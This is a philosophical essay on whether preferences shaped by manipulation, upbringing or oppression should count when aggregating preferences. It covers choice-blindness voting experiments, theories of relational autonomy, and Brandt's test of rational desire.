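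The hard-line reply doesn't establish that implanted preferences should count. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that our intuitions about manipulated people are really about their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. If he is right, Beth could be fully to blame for missing a friend's wedding to finish a paper, even though her devotion to papers lacked the authority of an autonomous preference. McKenna similarly suggests that manipulated people are as responsible as anyone else for what they do afterwards but, unlike other people, aren't responsible for the characters they act from.

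Even if a person isn't responsible for her values, her preferences may still count. Under English law, a competent patient's refusal of treatment has great authority regardless of whether she deserves credit or blame for her values. Pugh quotes Lord Donaldson's judgment that her reasons may be "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Some philosophers say that manipulation reduces blame without removing it. Partial blame is a familiar idea in sentencing, but it has no obvious connection with how much weight a vote should get.

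The attention to how an influence works does carry over. De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, a woman as sweet as Sally, whose values change in the same way because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. If we excuse Sally, we should probably excuse Natalie, even though nobody manipulated her. Someone who counts preferences as evidence of welfare should treat the two women alike, because neither woman's new values are connected to what she had learned about her own life. If preferences are instead counted to give each person an equal say, the psychologists' involvement seems to matter more, because they have gained influence over a second person's vote, while nobody gains such influence through the storm.

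### Ten years later

Imagine Beth keeps her new devotion for ten years. She writes two books, trains a generation of students and loses touch with the friends she used to see on Sundays. It would be strange to keep insisting that none of this is really her.

Sarah Buss, whose view Taylor defends and tries to complete, thinks that manipulated people can recover their autonomy, perhaps quickly. For Buss, people act autonomously unless the decisive influence on their intentions is a cause or symptom of human malfunctioning. An adult without a stable character that can guide her intentions is malfunctioning in this sense, so Beth is not autonomous on the first morning. She becomes autonomous once her new traits form a stable character, however she acquired them. Taylor agrees that recovery is possible but objects that Buss says little about how it happens. Time alone can't explain it, because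 the Beth who listened to Ann's arguments was autonomous by the next morning.

Reflection is the most obvious way an implanted value might become a person's own, but Beth may be judging her devotion by standards that were also implanted, like the woman whose movement taught her to value loyalty above everything. Beth's approval means more if some of her old standards survived, or if she has become able to give up her devotion and would have done so had she judged it unfavourably.

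New experience is better evidence, because the dean didn't choose what Beth would find. Suppose Beth spends a sabbatical living as she used to, with time for friends and music, and then goes back to her twelve-hour days. Her implanted values may have coloured the comparison, but she could still have found that she preferred her old life, and she didn't. McKenna points out that some new parents and religious converts change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. Few people would say that a father's love for his child isn't his own because it arrived suddenly. The comparison with Sally is imperfect, since her manipulators erased her competing values, while a new father usually still has old values by which to judge the change.

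Beth has also built a life on her devotion. Her students, books and reputation depend on it, so losing it now would hurt her, whatever its origin. The preference has therefore become much stronger evidence of what is good for her. But her later contentment doesn't validate her consent to a contract for longer hours that she signed the morning after the brainwashing. The dean still shouldn't have the brainwashers restore her old values without her agreement, because that would bypass her capacities a second time.

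McKenna also argues that history may not matter even at the start. Suppose a deity instantly creates a woman with Ann's values and apparent memories. McKenna thinks this "instant agent" is autonomous if Ann is, because she doesn't differ relevantly from an adult who grew from a designed zygote, and that adult doesn't differ relevantly from Ann. If the manipulated Beth is relevantly like the instant agent, she is autonomous on the first morning too.

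Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers resist this conclusion with an account of how autonomy develops. As Taylor explains it, each person has an evaluative scheme, which consists of the standards by which she assesses reasons, her long-term goals, her principles of deliberation and the motivation to act on them. Children have an initial scheme they didn't choose. Other people may shape it as long as they help the child become a healthy, autonomous adult. Once she has an evolved scheme of her own, interference is acceptable only if, guided by that scheme, she initiates it or permits it after the right kind of deliberation.

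This suggests a real difference between Beth and the instant agent. The deity gave the instant agent her first values, as parents do, and she was never in a position to refuse them. The dean, however, overrode values that Beth already had and that had led her to reject the life he wanted for her. The account leaves open how long the injury to Beth lasts, but it suggests that to recover she would need to develop a working evaluative scheme again and be able to revise it, including the parts the dean installed.

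It would be a mistake to turn this into a rule that an implanted preference counts in full after a fixed number of years. Such a rule would reward manipulators for starting early. It would also treat a Beth who had tested her devotion the same as one who had never been able to question it.

### Defending answers they never gave

No one can do to a volunteer what the dean did to Beth, but psychologists have studied a milder procedure called choice blindness. They show a volunteer answers that he or she did not give, present them as the volunteer's own, and ask for the reasons behind them.

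Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' survey answers in the final stretch of the 2010 Swedish election and asked them to explain the changed answers. Volunteers in Malmö and Lund stated their voting intention and then rated 12 policies on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as a higher petrol tax. Forty-seven of them discussed their real answers. For the other 113, the experimenter secretly filled in a form favouring the other side and stuck it over their answers. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person, and the experimenter asked each person to explain about four of them. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and many argued knowledgeably for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. When the experimenter added up the altered scores, 92% of these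 participants accepted a total that put them in the wrong political camp.

Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale towards the false result, compared with 1.7 points in the control group. Hall and colleagues say that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one side to the other, while 19% became undecided and 6% went from undecided to a clear intention. The researchers revealed the trick straight afterwards, so the study did not test whether the changes would have lasted. At least some participants did not regard the new position as theirs once they knew, including one who was relieved not to be a social democrat after all.

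In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before revealing the trick. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read their answers back, and the other half also had to justify them. All could press a button to change an answer. Participants accepted 51.6% of the altered answers in the first experiment, with 140 people recruited at Lund University, and 49.6% in a replication with 232. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of these ratings that were on the opposite side from the participant's original answer.

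| Type of answer | First experiment: minutes later | First experiment: a week later | Replication: minutes later | Replication: a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The effect lasted, but the rows for accepted answers make it look larger than it was. People tended to accept alterations to views they had been less confident about, which may be easier to change. A fairer comparison, between all the altered answers, including corrected ones, and the unaltered answers, shows a shift towards the false answer of about 13 points out of 100 within minutes and 5 points after a week in the first experiment, and 12 and 7 points in the replication.

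Strandberg and colleagues also found that accepting an altered answer moved participants' attitudes about 10 points further when they had justified it. This is some evidence that people can argue themselves into a view planted by someone else. But the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable, because participants who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the alterations. Across all altered answers, giving reasons made no statistically significant difference.

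Results elsewhere are mixed. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident in altered replies than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback can make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily".

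These experiments suggest that sincere endorsement and a fluent defence don't prove that a preference came from the person's own evaluation. They don't show that an implanted value can become one's own, because a week is a short time and an opinion about petrol tax doesn't direct a person's life the way Beth's values direct hers. The procedure also isn't clearly a case of bypassing, since participants could inspect the answer, argue about it and change it. They were working from a false record of what they thought, so they resemble the resident with the forged report more than Beth.

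People also adjust their preferences to fit their choices when no one has deceived them. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 2,191 participants, found that ordinary choosing has a moderate average effect on preferences (0.40 standard deviations). A voter who grows fonder of a party because she once chose it may have acquired part of her preference in much the same way as the Swedish participants. Discounting their preferences but not hers would have to be justified by the lie they were told about their earlier answers.

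## If society forms every preference, what separates manipulation from upbringing?

The Swedish participants changed their minds because an experimenter lied to them. Most social influence involves no lies or brainwashing. Parents praise some things and frown at others, schools teach a syllabus, and friends pass on their tastes. This ordinary influence helps cause every preference, so if it disqualified a preference, none would count. Anyone who wants to discount some preferences for their social origin must therefore say what was wrong with the influence besides its being social.

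There may be nothing else to find. A sceptic could accept this argument and conclude that aggregators should ignore origins altogether.

Mele's idea of bypassing is an obvious way to try to separate manipulation from upbringing, but it is awkward to apply to children. Beth's brainwashers bypassed capacities she already had. Parents start shaping a child before she has those capacities, and she develops them largely because of what her parents do. The philosopher Annette Baier calls people "second persons" because other people formed and cared for them first. If we treated all social influence as contamination, we would therefore condemn the process that makes people able to judge anything for themselves.

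### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers have done much of the work on this problem. Many at first distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to glorify a self-made man who needs nobody. Others kept the ideal and developed theories of relational autonomy, on which social relations help to produce autonomy or partly constitute it. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes these claims. On a causal view, teachers and friends matter because they help a person develop certain capacities, but whether she is autonomous depends only on her psychology. On a constitutive view, autonomy consists partly in her social position, so two people with identical psychologies could differ in autonomy because one is a serf.

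The theories also differ in how much they assume about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sorts them into procedural, weakly substantive and strongly substantive theories, and tests them on people whose preferences seem to serve their own oppression. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, for example, willingly buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and hardly forms interests of her own.

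In Marilyn Friedman's procedural theory, a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants she has endorsed on reflection, whatever they are. This works well for a woman who stays with an abusive husband because her religion forbids divorce and, having thought about it, she cares more about her religion than about her future freedom. Friedman can regret the choice and still regard it as the woman's own, although she thinks such a woman less autonomous than one who rejects subordination. The theory works less well for an eighteen-year-old student whom Paul Benson describes. She has good grades and many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money trying to get it. If she reflects on her standards of beauty and endorses them, Friedman has little ground for complaint.

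Diana Meyers, another proceduralist, thinks of autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. She can explain what is wrong when a girl's upbringing presents marriage and motherhood as the only serious options. The girl may make excellent day-to-day decisions without ever deciding whether she wants a career. But Meyers's account is less able to explain what is wrong when an oppressive community has given someone a harmonious set of values and she reflects on them skilfully. Meyers concedes that a smoothly functioning self might need a "drastic overhaul".

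The weakly substantive theories add a requirement about how people regard themselves. Benson imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a sign of instability. Because she trusts him and his science, she gradually stops seeing herself as competent to answer for what she does. Her reasoning is intact, so a procedural theorist might miss the damage, while Benson can say that she has lost the sense of self-worth that autonomy requires. His own example of the student is harder for him to explain, because she may feel perfectly competent to answer for her conduct by the fashion industry's standards, which she thinks are the right ones.

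Andrea Westlund requires a person to be ready to answer for her commitments when challenged. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. Only one is prepared to take up criticism and respond to it, even if it doesn't convince her, and Westlund counts only her as autonomous. Westlund calls her theory formal because it distinguishes between the two women without judging their religion, though Benson doubts that it is really free of values. A woman whose church has drilled her in replies to every objection is a difficult case. Her replies may be fluent and sincere, but the Swedish voters were also fluent when they defended answers they had never given.

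Marina Oshana has a constitutive theory, on which autonomy requires actual power over the main parts of one's life. One of her examples is a woman under the Taliban who isn't allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children and can't travel without a male relative. On her view, the woman isn't autonomous even if she is content, because other people are running her life. In Veltman and Piper's collection *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Benson objects that Oshana leaves no room for the autonomy of people who speak and answer for themselves under the same kind of injustice, such as the Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi. Oshana's theory also concerns whole lives, so it doesn't identify which of a person's preferences are suspect. She would even count a released prisoner who wants to go back to prison as autonomous.

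Natalie Stoljar does target particular preferences. She defends the "feminist intuition" that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. This gives the verdict many people want about the student, but it is much less convincing about the Sufi Pirzadi women of India. Uma Narayan describes them as living in relative seclusion and veiling in public. They know this limits their education and movement, but they value the modesty and standing it gives them. In the same collection, Meyers notices that Stoljar sometimes writes of preferences that such norms have "overly" influenced. That is more plausible, but it requires a way to decide how much influence is too much.

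Benson also writes that women whose autonomy has suffered from deep self-doubt still have full moral standing and full rights to take part in politics. If he is right, a correct theory of autonomy would not by itself entitle anyone to discount a vote. It might still help explain what is wrong with some influences, as three other proposals try to do.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that the problem is covert influence. An influence is covert if it could explain a person's preference only if she were unaware of it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval the audience wants ice cream and supposes that this is because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the frames, they may go on wanting it for reasons of their own,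 or they may come to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

Most preferences form without our noticing, but only some unnoticed influence is covert. The woman who learned to distrust companies from her mother may never have thought about where the distrust came from, but she could find out, decide that her mother was right and go on distrusting them. Colburn's criterion also seems to cover the forged emissions report, which the bypassing criterion did not, because a forgery persuades only people who don't know it is forged.

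Colburn holds that independence requires freedom from covert influence, but doesn't claim that this freedom is sufficient. A father who openly beats his son for reading novels isn't influencing him covertly, but Colburn can still look for another objection to him.

More seriously, Colburn's definition may cover a great deal of ordinary upbringing. His main example of covert influence is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, which Jon Elster made the standard case of an adaptive preference. Colburn argues that the fox couldn't keep giving sourness as his reason if he knew that he thought the grapes sour only because they were out of reach. But a religious believer would have similar trouble if she realised that she held her creed only because her parents did, and so might a monarchist or a meat-eater. Colburn could rightly reply that upbringing is seldom the only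 reason for a conviction, but then whether an influence counts as covert depends on how much of the explanation has to be hidden, and his definition gives no way to measure that.

### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that the men in her family can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and fully approves of her preference. Enoch thinks her approval makes the case worse, so he rejects every theory on which autonomy depends only on a person's inner states. He also doesn't think the content of her preference makes it nonautonomous, because another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a place where no custom demanded it, and her preference could be autonomous.

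He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if it was shaped in the appropriate way by unjust conditions that violated the person's own rights. By this criterion, the fox's preference does not have this defect, because nature put the grapes out of reach. It would have been defective if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had taken them away.

The words "in the appropriate way" are meant to exclude cases like this one. A kidnapper locks Enoch in a room for years with a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was a terrible injustice and it caused the preference, but its injustice was irrelevant to how he came to like the piano. Enoch admits that he can't state the general rule, and hopes that we often recognise a deviant causal chain when we see one.

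He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed compared with other causes. He also thinks a person can make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its history and endorsing it anyway. Her motives for endorsing it must not suffer from the same defect. The woman whose movement taught her to value loyalty, and who then approves of her training out of loyalty, does not meet this condition.

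*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives a counterexample. A gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't stop police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group, and over the years collective work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now choose it even if he could win by himself. Oppression produced this preference, and not just incidentally, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

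Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. In a society where the roles open to women require caring for others and the roles open to men reward self-interest, men and women might come to want, within reasonable limits, exactly what their roles provide. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are defective, but on Enoch's account, whether they are defective depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch can avoid this circularity in many real cases by appealing to rights that don't depend on what people want. A law that bars women from being engineers, for example, wrongs a woman even if she has never wanted to be one, but the circularity remains where the pressure is subtler than a law.

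For an aggregator, the greatest obstacle is that people disagree about justice. Enoch accepts that on a demanding theory of justice many preferences are less than fully autonomous, but he calls this a worry about politics, not about his theory. He adds that we can usually rely on clear examples of injustice. But citizens vote partly because they disagree about which institutions are unjust. An official who discounted preferences produced by unjust institutions would have to settle some of those disagreements before counting the votes. Enoch also distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word about one's life. He thinks injustice in a preference's history damages only the first, but a vote looks more like a share in the second.

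### An ornament, an operation and a child

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew asks why some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can support valid consent while others can't. He proposes that it depends on the mechanism that formed them.

In Pettigrew's first case, a visitor admires an ornament and the owner offers it as a gift. The owner always wants other people to have what they want, because the owner's family punished any attempt to seek something for oneself. This generosity developed as self-protection, since people who really want what their family demands won't slip up and get punished. The preference is sincere, and the owner endorses it. Pettigrew thinks taking the ornament would still be wrong, though perhaps less wrong than taking it without an offer.

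In the next case, a patient agrees to experimental surgery that might cure a disabling illness or kill them. The patient's society teaches, through films, school lessons and political debate, that only productive lives have value, and that being productive means doing the kind of work the illness would prevent. The patient therefore forms a false belief about what makes any life worth living, and then a personal preference to match. Pettigrew thinks the surgeon does not act well by operating, even with a signed consent form.

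Holt has never wanted children. Their society punishes childless people in many ways, and their partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in and has a child without wanting one. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Imaginative games that once seemed dull become a way to bond, and correcting the child's behaviour no longer seems authoritarian. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, the consent will be fully effective.

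All three people formed their preferences under unjust pressure, but Holt's preference changed through attention to what it was about. Pettigrew compares this to Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and undignified, thinks about her again more carefully, and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

He explains the difference by how much room and what resources each mechanism leaves for a person's agency. The threat of punishment left the ornament's owner little room to decide what to want. The patient had some room but lacked resources, such as access to other ways of thinking about a good life. Holt's society and partner forced them into long contact with a child but let them make up their own mind about it. This also explains the case of Pettigrew's activist, who came to value collective work by doing it. It also gives a reason for the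 verdict on Enoch's piano case, which Enoch supported only with an intuition about deviant causes.

But attention is also open to abuse. Whoever decides what a person will spend years attending to has a good deal of control over what she will come to love, and Holt ended up wanting what the partner had wanted all along. An army that conscripts boys at sixteen may produce men who sincerely love soldiering because they have paid close attention to it. Pettigrew could answer that Holt had lived for years as a childless adult and could compare the two lives, while the boys had nothing to compare. That seems right, but it means attention is not enough without alternatives. A child who grows up in one way of life has given it close attention for eighteen years and has often seen little else. Her upbringing looks fine when judged by attention but poor when judged by resources, and Pettigrew doesn't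 say which criterion should take priority.

### Church, school, music and a cult

Four people live near the proposed incinerator. Ruth's parents brought her up in their faith, answered her questions and let her read what she liked. Tom learned to admire his country's founders from a compulsory national curriculum that left out a massacre they had ordered. Priya hated free jazz but came to love it after her brother played it in the next room every evening for a year. Leah joined a cult as an adult. The cult was candid about its rules, but it punishes doubt and forbids contact with outsiders.

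The table applies the three criteria to them. Pettigrew's proposal covers only unjust social pressure, so his column extends it beyond what he proposed. "No objection" means only that the criterion gives no reason for a discount.

| Person | Colburn: did the influence have to stay hidden? | Enoch: did injustice to the person shape the preference? | Pettigrew: was there room, and were there resources? |
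|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Unclear, if she has no reason for her faith apart from her parents' teaching | No objection, unless her parents violated her rights | No objection |
| Tom | Suspect, if his admiration depends on the omission | Suspect, if pupils have a right to honest history | Suspect, if he had no other source |
| Priya | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Leah | No objection | Depends on whether rules she accepted violate her rights | Suspect |

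Priya is the easy case, at least as long as she likes the music itself. If she instead likes it because her brother's friends are glamorous, and would lose interest on realising this, Colburn's covert influence criterion counts against her taste, while Enoch's criterion doesn't. Treating a teenager's taste in music as the product of manipulation would be odd, so this is some evidence that Colburn's criterion covers too much.

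Colburn's and Pettigrew's views differ on Leah's case. Colburn says that when brainwashers recruit someone, an observer explaining her commitment will ignore her own account of her conversion. Leah's cult didn't need to brainwash her because it could rely on punishment and isolation, which don't have to be secret. Pettigrew's criterion still explains why her devotion is suspect. Enoch's verdict depends on whether an adult can waive the rights that the cult infringes, and people who agree about every fact of her life could disagree about that.

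The same criterion explains why Ruth and Leah differ even if their doctrines are identical. Ruth could read other books and would not have lost her family by leaving. Many real upbringings, both religious and secular, fall somewhere between theirs. Pettigrew's view therefore suggests that upbringing turns into manipulation by degrees, as parents and teachers leave a child fewer alternatives and make them harder to choose.

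Tom's preference is suspect on all three criteria, but each gives a different reason and suggests a different remedy. Colburn's objection would no longer apply if Tom learned about the massacre and still admired the founders on balance. Enoch's might require more, such as Tom understanding that the state had wronged him. On Pettigrew's view, the schools should have given him other ways of thinking while he was still forming his opinions. None of the criteria rules out a compulsory curriculum as such. Pupils who are made to study their country's history for ten years, including the massacre, may be better able to disagree with their teachers than pupils who never studied it.

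A practical advantage of Pettigrew's criterion is that officials can often check, without examining anyone's mind, whether a government banned books or a sect punished people for leaving. But these facts describe a whole environment and don't show whose preferences it produced. Tom's classmates all sat through the same lessons, but some rejected them, and others would have admired the founders whatever the school had taught. An official who wanted to discount only the preferences the curriculum produced would be tempted to identify them by what people now think, and would then discount everyone who admires the founders.

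## Does learning the cause of a desire discredit it?

Tom could test his admiration for the founders by reading about the massacre, picturing it as clearly as possible, returning to it on several days, and seeing whether he still admires the men who ordered it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt defined a rational desire as one that survives roughly this procedure.

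Brandt tests desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts her desires with relevant information, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time (quoted in Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*). She needs no therapist, and she may use the accepted science of her day, other facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and logic (Velleman 1988, *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*). Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. He doesn't mean that people who lack a rational desire are making a mistake.

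He applied the test to intrinsic desires, where a person wants something for its own sake. Information unsurprisingly affects desires for something as a means to an end. Someone who wants an umbrella only to stay dry, for example, will stop wanting it when she hears that the rain has passed.

### How reminders could weaken a desire

Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. If something neutral keeps occurring with something pleasant or painful, a person can come to like or dislike the neutral thing, and the reaction can spread to whatever resembles it. If the neutral thing keeps occurring alone, the reaction can die out, which psychologists call extinction. Noticing how the neutral thing differs from what once accompanied it also helps. Brandt thought that vivid, repeated thoughts could have some of the same effect. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality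 and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives the example of an adult who craves condensed milk because it accompanied care in infancy. On Brandt's view, the craving is irrational if it depends on mistakenly linking milk with care and overlooking what friends could provide.

Brandt describes four kinds of mistaken desire. Some depend on a false belief, as when a woman can't stand mussels because she wrongly thinks they once made her ill. Others are artificial products of how a culture passes on its attitudes. A third kind comes from generalising from an untypical example, as when a man dislikes dogs because a bad-tempered one bit him. The fourth kind is exaggerated by early deprivation, such as an urge to hoard money long after a person has stopped being poor.

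Suppose Owen's parents despised manual work. They were curt with the electrician, joked about him afterwards, and laughed when six-year-old Owen said he would like that job. Their contempt hurt him, and eventually just thinking about the job hurt too. At thirty, Owen is bored with his office job and enjoys fixing his friends' wiring, but he still recoils from the idea of retraining as an electrician.

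To apply Brandt's test, Owen would picture an electrician's working day in detail, including the pay and the hours. He would remind himself that the sneering came from his parents and isn't part of the work. He would do this many times, preferably while thinking about retraining. Each time he imagined the job without the sneering, the association should weaken a little. If the aversion faded, it was irrational. If he still didn't want the job because he hates crawling through lofts, his aversion would pass the test.

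Brandt excludes evaluative language, the influence of someone's prestige, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced relaxation, because each could bring in someone else's values. A friend therefore couldn't help someone by telling him that manual work is nothing to be ashamed of. The restriction should appeal to anyone aggregating preferences who wants to correct them without taking a side on what people ought to want.

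### Which facts, and how vividly?

The same facts can be represented in many ways, and Velleman argues that what a person ends up wanting may depend on which representation she uses. A one-in-a-million risk of cancer from the incinerator could appear as a number, as a short bar next to a tall one for smoking, or as a film of one dying man. All three could be accurate and still lead a resident to different preferences. Brandt could ask her to go through all of them, but he admits, in passages that Piper quotes, that people can't hold everything in mind adequately, or even equally, at once, and can only do their best. That answer is reasonable if all the representations lead her to the same preference, but if they don't, whoever chooses their order and medium may also be choosing what she ends up wanting.

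Allan Gibbard objects in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vivid awareness of a truth can distort a desire instead of correcting it. A woman who keeps picturing what is going on in the other guests' stomachs may stop wanting to go to dinner parties, though there was nothing wrong with wanting to go. *Beyond the Obvious*, a psychology paper about mental imagery, offers some support for this worry, citing experiments in which vivid information carried disproportionate weight in people's judgements. Brandt's defenders can reply that repetition dulls the shock, much as medical students get used to dissection. It probably often does, but Brandt's definition also has to work when the shock doesn't wear off.

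Loeb (1995) traces such difficulties to a feature of every theory that defines a person's good by what she would want if fully informed. These theories count whatever desires the information would cause, but the idea was attractive because being informed seemed to improve her desires. The stomach example shows that a true thought can change a desire without improving it.

Piper has a different complaint about relevance. For Brandt, information is relevant to a desire if and only if it affects the desire. Suppose a man wants to drink himself into oblivion, and nothing he reads about liver disease changes that. Piper argues that, by Brandt's definition, the medical facts are then irrelevant to the desire, and the desire counts as rational. Brandt chose this definition because it avoids any judgement about which facts ought to move people. But it also means we can't criticise the drinker for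 failing to take the facts seriously.

According to Sennett, Norman Daniels also thinks the procedure is too weak, because it can't remove clearly mistaken desires that resist facts and logic. Brandt could strengthen it with drugs or rewards, but then the therapist might decide what the patient should want. Daniels's larger criticism is that Brandt can't consistently hold both that justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone and that a moral code must appeal to people's actual or rational desires. Owen's case suggests one source of tension. If his aversion survives, a code that appeals to it relies on something that came from his parents' snobbery, not from facts or logic. Brandt could answer that the aversion's survival is itself a fact, however the aversion began, but an aggregator that accepted this answer would no longer be judging desires by their origins.

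### A test that rewards deep conditioning

Brandt noticed that some likings and aversions might resist every attempt to change them because people learned them so firmly when they were young. "By my definition these qualify as rational," he wrote. Sennett finds this hard to accept, since the definition would apply to an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends.

The consequence is worse for manipulated preferences. A regime that indoctrinates children from age four to eighteen is more likely to produce desires that pass Brandt's test than one that relies on posters before an election. Mele's unsheddable values, such as Beth's devotion to philosophy, are an even clearer case. If even vivid information can't weaken her devotion, the test counts it as rational. The same is true of the killer's values that the psychologists gave Sweet Sally.

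The test can also discredit harmless desires. Priya's love of free jazz might fade if she reminded herself every morning that it began with her brother's record player. Brandt worried about this. In a passage that Piper quotes, he considered calling a response irrational if enough reminders could conceivably narrow or partly extinguish it. A liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and "virtually all learned likes and desires" would then be irrational. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that the reminders would actually diminish it.

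Piper replies that "would actually" still describes an imagined situation, so Brandt has not moved from what is conceivable to what really happens. If he had written "will", the test would be empirical, but he would have to run it before calling any desire rational, and he wants to defend benevolence in advance. Her objection seems to overlook that a claim about an imagined situation can be empirical. "This glass would break if I dropped it" is an example, and it is a stronger claim than that the glass could conceivably break. But we know much less about what a year of reminders would do to a particular person's affection for her mother than we know about dropped glasses.

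Even a perfect prediction would show an aggregator only how firmly a desire is fixed, and manipulation can produce firmly fixed desires as easily as upbringing can. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational desires, for those the procedure doesn't affect. This avoids calling the alcoholic's craving rational. But a lifelong love of the sea might belong in the same category, so placing a desire there couldn't justify discounting it.

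### Debunking without the genetic fallacy

Once Owen learns where his aversion came from, he could decide, without waiting to see whether it fades, that he has little reason to go along with it. Debunking an attitude means undermining it in this way, by showing that its cause is unconnected to what would justify it.

Such arguments risk the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting something merely because of where it came from. Owen's parents were snobs, but that doesn't mean he would enjoy being an electrician. Even if a resident heard from a habitual liar that the incinerator will poison the river, the claim may still be true.

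In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter avoids the fallacy by claiming only that information debunks an attitude if having the information makes the attitude less rational to hold. Even a true belief can lose support this way. In one of his examples, someone has learned all he knows about Jupiter's moon Europa from an eminent astrobiologist, then discovers that she loves misleading non-scientists. What she said may be true, but he no longer has a good reason to think so.

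A simple debunking argument about desires would go like this:

1. Something unconnected with whether the thing is worth wanting had a large part in causing the desire.
2. If a desire has such a cause, it is less rational to keep it.
3. So it is less rational to keep this desire.

The second premise is false, as Schechter shows with a parallel case about belief. He felt hungry, looked in the fridge and saw that its bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but it put him in a position to see it. Similarly, Priya's brother introduced her to the music, and she came to like what she heard.

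Schechter thinks that what matters is whether the person can still explain how she came to have a "fitting", or roughly correct, attitude. Learning about causes can rule out explanations that she would otherwise have relied on. Applied to Owen, the argument becomes:

1. His aversion to the job is fitting only if the job would be bad for him in some way.
2. His parents' contempt produced the aversion, and would have done so whether or not the job suited him.
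3. Nothing else he knows explains how he would have acquired a fitting aversion to it.
4. So it is less rational for him to keep the aversion, or to rely on it when choosing a career.

This version distinguishes some cases of manipulation from some cases of upbringing. The forged emissions report would have been favorable whether or not the plant was safe. A mother who distrusts companies because two of them cheated her has passed on a distrust connected with how companies behave. But if she distrusts them because of a horoscope, her daughter's distrust is as open to doubt as the other resident's trust, even though nobody deceived the daughter on purpose.

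Schechter points out that misleading evidence about a desire's cause has the same debunking effect as accurate evidence, which gives manipulators another method. The company could falsely tell its opponents that a rival firm had paid for the articles that alarmed them, and reasonable opponents might then trust their worries less. An aggregator that discounted debunked preferences would reward the company for lying.

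### What would make a basic want mistaken?

The argument about Owen depends on its first premise, which gives a condition that his aversion might fail to meet. Such a condition is easy to state for beliefs, which are fitting if they are true. Schechter suggests that a fear is fitting only if there is real danger, and that a desire for something as a means is fitting only if that thing is a good means. It is much less clear what condition a desire for something for its own sake could fail to meet.

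Sennett finds a related difference between how beliefs and desires change. Drugs can alter beliefs, but only by disrupting the normal process of forming them, in which facts and logic have a special place. Desires respond to facts, but also to drugs, rewards and conditioning. If a desire fades after someone thinks about the facts, that doesn't show it was answerable to them all along, any more than its fading after medication would show it was really about brain chemistry.

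Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that basic desires can't be rational or irrational, in which case learning what caused them can't make them less rational. Hubin adds that whether a desire is basic depends on how it relates to the person's other attitudes now, not on its history. A man may have started running to lose weight but now want to run for its own sake. Telling him that running never did much for his weight would not give him a reason to stop.

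Schechter is inclined to disagree with the Humeans. In his example, someone wants to dance like a chicken, for no further reason, then learns that a party entertainer hypnotised him into wanting to. The discovery seems to discredit the desire. To explain why, Schechter suggests that a basic desire may be fitting only if it is authentically due to the person or the person has ratified it. But he also says this requirement is delicate to state without condemning what people acquire through testimony or training. Frankfurt and Christman were trying to solve the same problem. To use debunking as its formation criterion, an aggregator would first need a theory of which desires are a person's own.

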